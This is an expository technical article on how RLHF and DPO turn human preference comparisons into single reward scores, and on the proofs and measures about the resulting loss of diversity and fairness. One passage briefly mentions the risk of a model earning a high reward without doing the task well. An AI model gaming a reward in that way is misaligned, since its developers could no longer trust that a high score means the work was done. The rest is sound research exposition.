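# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: single-value reward models and the loss of diversity and calibration

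## How preference training works, and where single values enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful reply to someone nervous about giving a talk, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same choices without a separate reward model.

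Both methods turn the choices into one number per answer and push the language model towards the answers with the highest numbers. Critics argue that this makes the model's answers more alike and its confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. This criticism is hard to assess because the score, the rule for using the score, the people who made the choices and the other stages of training could each be responsible.

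Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had later training, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it includes preference training.

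### From video clips to chat assistants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tried preference training on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used for chatbots. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The method fitted a reward function to their choices while training an agent to maximise that reward. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

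Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, building InstructGPT from GPT-3. Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT then made the method famous, and DPO followed in 2023.

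Preference training is now one stage among several. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers and mostly teaches format. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that people notice but struggle to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check each answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the known solution, so it needs no human preferences.

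How much developers use the middle stage depends on what the model is for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about reinforcement learning in post-training, describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe without RLHF. Every prompt in its training set has an automatic correctness check, so the developers didn't need a learned reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

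*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, keeps RLHF as the last of eight training stages, after SFT, reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The researchers ordered the stages by how easily a model could earn a high reward without doing the task well, and they judged the preference reward the riskiest. They commissioned no new human labels. RLHF raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on the benchmark's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%.

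Training recipes in 2026 use preference training mainly for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. These requests also tend to have many acceptable answers, so a loss of variety would matter most there. Since a released model may have gone through half a dozen other training stages, its lack of variety does not by itself show that RLHF was the cause.

### From paired choices to a score

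The pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues used is still the standard example. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, with about 13,000 prompts in the training set. The resulting SFT model is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model that later training keeps the new model close to.

In the second step, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison records the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, but not how much the contractor preferred $y_w$ or why.

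The reward model is a copy of an SFT model with a new final layer. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next token, the new one produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for the whole answer. To learn from comparisons, the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers with the scores $s_1=r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2=r(x,y_2)$ it reads:

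$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1-s_2), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers the first answer, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as the first answer's score rises further above the second's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts the chance that one player beats the other.

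Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows quickly when the order is wrong.

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, and the gap $d$ is A's score minus B's, the average loss per comparison is $-0.8\log\sigma(d)-0.2\log\sigma(-d)$. This is lowest where $\sigma(d)=0.8$, which gives $d=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and a loss of 0.50. A gap of zero, which corresponds to an even split, gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3, which corresponds to 95% choosing A, gives 0.65 because the 20% who chose B add heavily to the loss. The fitted scores therefore preserve the 80–20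 split, which matters for any claim that a single number "forgets" the minority.

Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt affect the predicted choices. Adding a constant to all of those scores changes no prediction, so scores of 0 and 1.39 predict the same choices as scores of 10 and 11.39. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level of the scores by shifting them so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

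A rater's choice also doesn't show the reason for it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one short but missing an important caveat. A rater picks the cautious one. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the rater would prefer. The reward model has to infer this from many other comparisons, and its scores outside the range of those comparisons are extrapolations.

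A reward model predicts labellers' choices fairly well on comparisons like those it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted those four groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

### The objective and its optimum

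The third step, reinforcement learning, treats the language model as a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. This step needs prompts but no new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts.

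Simply maximising the score would be a mistake, even with good data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine two answers of which 51% of labellers prefer the first. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives that answer every time, even though 49% of labellers prefer the other. In practice, the reward model is also trained on a certain kind of text, and an unconstrained policy can find strange text that happens to score well.

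Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, whose weight is set by $\beta$. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The designers of the method therefore foresaw the loss of variety and included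 a guard against it, though it may not be strong enough at the usual settings.

The example with two answers shows the trade-off. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, A scores 1.39, B scores 0, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| A 100% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

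Staying put and going all the way to A are equally good, and the mixture in between beats both.

That 0.92 is in fact the best possible value, and the best policy has a simple general form. The derivation takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. With $x$ and $y$ left out for brevity, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-r/\beta\big].$$

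Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta=\log\pi^*+\log Z$. Put this into the expression above and it becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x).$$

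The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so minimising the objective means minimising the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore $\pi=\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised. Zhao derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

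For any two answers the formula gives a ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by $\ln 4$ and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring answer 4 to 1, which matches the raters' split. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy favor that answer more strongly than the raters do. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual values between 0.01 and 0.1. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward, and any tendency of the reference model to favor certain answers carries over into the optimal policy.

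No one computes $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ by sampling, and may stop well short of it. A theorem about $\pi^*$ therefore describes the policy that training moves towards, and we have to measure a given model to find out where it ended up.

### How DPO skips the reward model

The formula for the optimum takes a reward and returns a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that it also runs backwards. For any policy, one can work out the reward that would make it optimal. Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

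$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model can report the probability of any given text. The second contains the intractable sum. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers. It cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

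This is the same freedom that leaves the level of the scores meaningless. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training on this loss resembles ordinary supervised learning. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate. In the running example, with an even reference and $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A four times as often as B, which is the same 80–20 policy that RLHF produced.

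DPO thus has no separate reward model, but it still gives each answer a single score. The score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

Under ideal conditions, the two methods always reach the same optimal policy $\pi^*$. These conditions are that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are plentiful and cover all the answers, both networks can represent any function they need to, and both training runs reach their best point with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. The methods then agree because the choices determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

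Real training meets none of these conditions fully. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it never scores new answers from the policy as it changes. RLHF does, but its reward model may score them wrongly. In the summarisation test of Rafailov and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which RLHF with a reward model outperformed DPO. So although proofs about the shared optimum apply to both methods, an experiment on one provides only suggestive evidence about the other.

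### Mode collapse and ways to measure it

In *mode collapse*, a model's answers concentrate on a few types when many would be acceptable. (The similar term "model collapse" refers to the decay that sets in when models train on text that other models generated.) Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both sample stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Each story is fine by itself, and the problem becomes apparent only when one reads several.

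Preference training is meant to make some answers rarer, so a narrower range of answers is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Critics of mode collapse object to the loss of answers that are equally good or that reflect differences among people.

Researchers usually measure variety by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Three measures are common.

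Distinct n-grams measures the variety of wording in a sample. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in the sample divided by the total number of n-grams.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Embedding distance is the average of 1 minus this similarity over all pairs of answers.

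The Vendi score measures variety as an effective number of different answers. Dividing the table of similarities between all *n* answers by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and the score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a model answers the request "Please suggest a drink" four times. In the table below, sentences that name different drinks have a similarity of 0.8, and rewordings that name the same drink have a similarity of 0.95. These values are invented for illustration.

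| Four answers | Distinct 2-grams | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would suggest coffee", four times | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same with coffee three times, tea once | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| The same with coffee, tea, water, juice | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| "I would suggest coffee", "How about a coffee", "Try some nice coffee", "Coffee is my pick" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.22 |

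The last row gets the highest possible score for wording diversity, although the model suggests only coffee. The other two measures place it below the row with a single tea. A finding that training "reduced diversity" may therefore hold for one measure but not another. The embedding measures also depend on what the embedding model represents as similar. Four different drinks get a Vendi score of only 1.80 here because the sentences are otherwise identical.

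Nonsense also raises all three measures of variety, so they need to be reported with a measure of quality. Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of their DPO model to 1.4, which flattens its probabilities and makes rare tokens more frequent. One of the two new stories had a different doctor and a sister in place of the father, while the other broke down halfway into fragments of code.

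### What one score per answer leaves out

Measures of variety can show that a model's outputs have become less varied, but they give little evidence of the cause. One possible cause is the reward model's single score, which leaves out at least three things that the raters' choices may contain or could have contained.

The best-fitting gap between two answers' scores doesn't show how much data it is based on. If 4 out of 5 raters prefer A to B, the gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and it is the same if 800 out of 1,000 do. A standard 95% interval for the true share who prefer A runs from about 77% to 82% in the large sample, but from about 31% to 97% in the small one, so B might well be the more popular answer there. The gap is a *point estimate*, a single best-fitting value with no range around it, and the reinforcement learning that follows relies on it equally in both cases. With only one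 rater and one pair, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A reward model avoids this because it must fit many prompts with the same parameters, but its score for a rare kind of prompt therefore depends mostly on what it learned from other kinds.

Preference training does not require a single-value reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different resamplings of the data and used the predictors' disagreement, a measure of uncertainty, to decide which clips to show the raters next. However, the agent received only the average of the predictions, so its reward did not reflect that uncertainty. Disagreement was also a crude guide for choosing clips, and on some tasks using it made the results worse.

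More data does not remove disagreement between people. Suppose again that A wins 80% of comparisons. Every rater might lean mildly towards A and pick it four times out of five, or four fifths of the raters might always want A and the rest always want B, because they differ in age, expertise, politics or how they read the question. A rater's identity and circumstances are called *hidden context* because they affect the choice but are not inputs to the reward model. The fitted gap is therefore $\ln 4$ in both cases. A model that usually answers A serves everyone tolerably in the first case but fails the same fifth of people each time in the second.

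People often disagree about which text is better. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they differed on more than a quarter of comparisons, even after screening and training. Stiennon and colleagues, who wrote the labelling instructions for their summaries, agreed with one another 73% of the time. In earlier experiments, which asked raters to choose the best of four texts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate for HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons.

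It is unclear how much of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Raters get tired, click the wrong button, and have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Slocum and colleagues think that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be noise. If so, favouring the majority answer corrects errors, and a method that reproduced every split would reproduce the errors too. A single score is not enough to distinguish noise from differences in taste, which requires repeated judgements from the same people or some record of who they are.

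Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. Suppose three raters rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To reproduce these majorities, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, where the true split is 67 to 33. With equal scores, the optimal policy is the reference model.

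Theorists define the best policy differently for such cases. Rafailov and colleagues mention the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. In the three-way cycle, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. It has to vary its answers because any fixed answer loses to one of the others two times out of three, whereas the even mixture wins half the time against each of them. Several groups have designed training methods that allow for cycles, though Slocum and colleagues object that these methods need complicated multi-agent reinforcement learning.

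## Proofs about the reward score: what one number per answer leaves out

A reward model gives every answer a number even when no set of numbers fits the raters' choices, as in the three-way cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context affects the choices, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule.

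### The fitted score is a Borda ranking

Take one prompt and a fixed list of $m$ answers. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share against the whole list:

$$B(a)=\frac1m\sum_{c}p(a,c).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these conditions, $r(a)>r(b)$ exactly when $B(a)>B(b)$.

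The proof is short in the form given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, who trace its main step back to the mathematician Zermelo. At the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Writing this out gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{c}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=B(a)\qquad\text{for every answer } a.$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the average win rate in the data. Replacing $r(a)$ on the left with a variable $t$ gives an increasing function of $t$ that is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

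The fit therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, but it can get individual pairs wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. Answer *a* has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer *b* has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and *c* has a value of 2 for everyone. People always choose the answer they value more. The Borda counts are 0.57 for *a*, 0.60 for *b* and 0.33 for *c*, and solving the equation above gives scores of about 1.03, 1.17 and 0.

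| Pair | Share in the data | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 46% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 74% |
| *b* over *c* | 90% | 76% |

Most people prefer *a* to *b*, and *a* also has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 and 2). However, *b* gets the highest fitted score because it beats *c* by so much.

The ranking also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose we add two paraphrases of *b* that tie with *b* and do as well as *b* against *a* and *c*. The Borda count of *a* becomes 0.58 and that of *b* becomes 0.56, so *a* now leads even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues note that language models readily produce such near-copies. They describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but using it requires deciding which answers count as close.

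Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and each option from 0.8 up was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal chances. Average value therefore rose across the whole range, while the Borda count fell by about half at 0.8. The learned scores followed the Borda count.

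### When a few people gain a lot

The same paper gives a more concrete example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF makes the assistant mention it less.

Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit from hearing about the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 10=+1.2$. But if students choose the answer that is better for them, 80% choose silence, and the fitted score for silence is higher by $\ln 4\approx1.39$, whether the other 20% would gain 10 units or 1,000.

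Siththaranjan and colleagues use an identity to explain how average benefit differs from the Borda count. Average benefit is the average of what an answer is worth to each person, while the Borda count is the average of the answer's percentile in each person's ranking of all the answers. A gain of 10 and a gain of 1,000 can therefore both count simply as "better than the alternative". The researchers don't treat average benefit as the right standard in every case. Giving full weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but it could be dangerous where a few people hold extreme ones.

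They also prove that the two standards agree under a certain condition. An answer's value to a person is its average value across people plus that person's deviation from the average. If the deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers, and small differences between them can occur, the fitted scores rank answers by average benefit. Random slips and mild differences in taste can meet this condition. The grant example doesn't, because silence is worth the same to everyone, while the grant information is worth 2.2 less than its average to most students and 8.8 more to the others.

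So the score goes wrong when some answers divide people more than others do. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and they repeat the classic criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. Favouring bland answers would directly reduce variety, but this is only a tendency. If 80% of people gained 1 unit from a divisive answer and 20% lost 10, the fitted score would favour that answer even though its average benefit is −1.2.

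### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm, however it fits the scores, can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations and two answers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, *b* is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the other, *b* is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer *b* and half prefer *a*, so the algorithm receives the same comparison data and must return the same scores. Those scores rank the answers wrongly for at least one population.

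*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result that holds even when people agree. Two policies differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one. Comparisons show which answer is better on each prompt but not which prompt matters more, so they can't determine which policy is better overall. The paper proves that data on how much people would pay for the better answer are enough to determine this.

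Some of the missing information is easier to obtain. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of types in the population, under some conditions on how preferences vary. The InstructGPT developers had repeated choices from the same people, since each contractor ranked answers to hundreds of prompts, but the standard loss pools these choices across contractors.

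A close vote may also mean that raters couldn't see the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the example of a fluent answer that is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value times the rater's attention, plus a default leaning towards one of the answers. Comparisons reveal only this total, so a large difference that raters barely notice looks the same as a small one that they notice easily.

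How long people take to choose can help separate these cases. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people said which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, so this result only justifies recording response times in preference data to see whether they help.

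### When no set of scores fits

Xing also states exactly when Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce every split. For each pair of answers, let $\ell_{ij}=\ln\frac{p(i,j)}{1-p(i,j)}$ be the log-odds. If the scores fit, then $\ell_{ij}=r(i)-r(j)$, so the log-odds around any closed loop of answers sum to zero because the scores cancel. Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, some set of scores fits every pair.

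Under this condition, if A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A has to beat C by 16 to 1, or about 94% to 6%. With any other split, no scores fit exactly. In the example with 60%, 60% and 90%, the loop adds up to $\ln 1.5+\ln 9-\ln 1.5\approx2.2$.

A weaker condition is enough if the scores only need to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The 60–60–90 example has no cycle, so there are scores that rank *a* above *b* above *c*. Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't find them because it also fits the sizes of the majorities.

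Uneven attention can also cause this failure. Xing obtains splits of about 60%, 60% and 88% from raters who would all agree, on reflection, that A is better than B and B better than C, but who notice the difference between B and C more easily. The fit again ranks B first, and the comparisons alone don't show whether different values or uneven attention caused it.

Real votes also break the loop condition, but only slightly. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p=0.008$). Yet the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, about as much as predicting an even split for a pair that really divides 53.5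 to 46.5. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the result to $p=0.06$. Xing also gave each model a single score across many prompts, so the fit could be worse for individual answers to one contested prompt.

### What happens to a 51–49 split

With only two answers, the fitted scores preserve a 51–49 split as well as an 80–20 one. The 51–49 split becomes a score gap of $\ln(51/49)\approx0.04$. The split is lost later, when optimising with a small $\beta$ produces a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer.

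Fitting the reward score discards how much each side cares and who is on each side. With more than two answers, the fitted scores can also get the split wrong, as when a 60–40 majority for *a* becomes a predicted 54–46 majority for *b*.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems discard the split even earlier, before training, by collapsing the votes on each pair into a single majority label and treating the other votes as noise. Training then treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote. Scores fitted to these labels rank answers by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. This would put *a* first in the three-answer example, but the scores would not reflect the sizes of the majorities.

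A reward model can also make errors because it has to score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. Even when every rater prefers one answer to another, the fitted model can rank the preferred answer lower, because other comparisons have more influence on the shared weights. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

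Even a perfectly recorded split may not help the minority. In the grant example, a policy that matched the 80–20 vote would mention the grant to a random fifth of students. Its answers would be more varied than if it never mentioned the grant, but four out of five low-income students would still not hear about it. To reach them, the assistant would need information about each student's income, which it could get by asking.

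### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value users can lose. Each user values each answer between 0 and 1. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the average value that was possible.

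The proofs assume that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. The user picks answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $u(x)$ is the value of $x$ to that user and $\eta$ measures how strongly differences in value affect the choice. If a user picks an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 only 1% of the time, then $\eta=\ln 99\approx4.6$.

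Randomness in people's choices helps here, because people who care a lot choose more consistently than people who hardly care. If the students in the grant example chose each answer with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in units, those who lose 1 would pick silence only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 would nearly always pick the grant. Silence would get 58% of the votes instead of 80%. The data would then partly reflect how strongly the students feel, but silence would still win.

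It can't all get in, because $\sigma$ flattens out as differences grow. Suppose that 19% of users value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With $\eta=4.6$, every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer is worth 0.19 on average and the others about 0.08, but the votes give no hint of which answer is special. Using populations of this kind, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

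$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{4\sigma(\eta)-2},$$

which is 2.34 for $\eta=4.6$ and approaches $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. Its preference model takes two answers at once, rather than scoring each separately, and estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the first. Training is a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and the preferred answer wins. The aim is to find the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent, and in practice the policy trains against versions of itself. If the policy can move any distance from the reference model, the ideal result for a single prompt is the von Neumann winner.

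The guarantee follows from the game. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average value. For values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Let $u$ be the value of the Nash policy's answer and $v$ the value of the best policy's answer. When we average over users and answers, the left side is at least zero. Rearranging the right side then shows that the best policy's average value is at most $D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's.

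Nash learning can still lead to mode collapse. Halpern and colleagues point out that if one answer beats every other, the unconstrained Nash policy always gives that answer. A 51–49 majority is enough. In the grant example, the policy would never mention the grant. It needs to mix answers only when the majorities form a cycle or tie.

RLHF and DPO have the same weaker guarantees, since the two methods are equivalent in this setting. The figures in brackets come from putting $\eta=4.6$ into the formulas of Gölz and colleagues.

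| Method | Worst case without a KL limit | Worst case with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ (2.34) | about $\eta/2$ (2.34) |
| RLHF and DPO | between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ (3.15 to 5.50) | at least exponential in $\eta$ |

### Why the KL limit makes RLHF worse

The KL limit raises the worst-case loss, even though it is meant to keep the policy safe. Gölz and colleagues use a fixed cap on the KL divergence, which they prove equivalent to the usual penalty. Without the cap, RLHF only has to get the top answer roughly right, but the cap may prevent the policy from reaching that answer, which makes the ranking of the remaining answers important.

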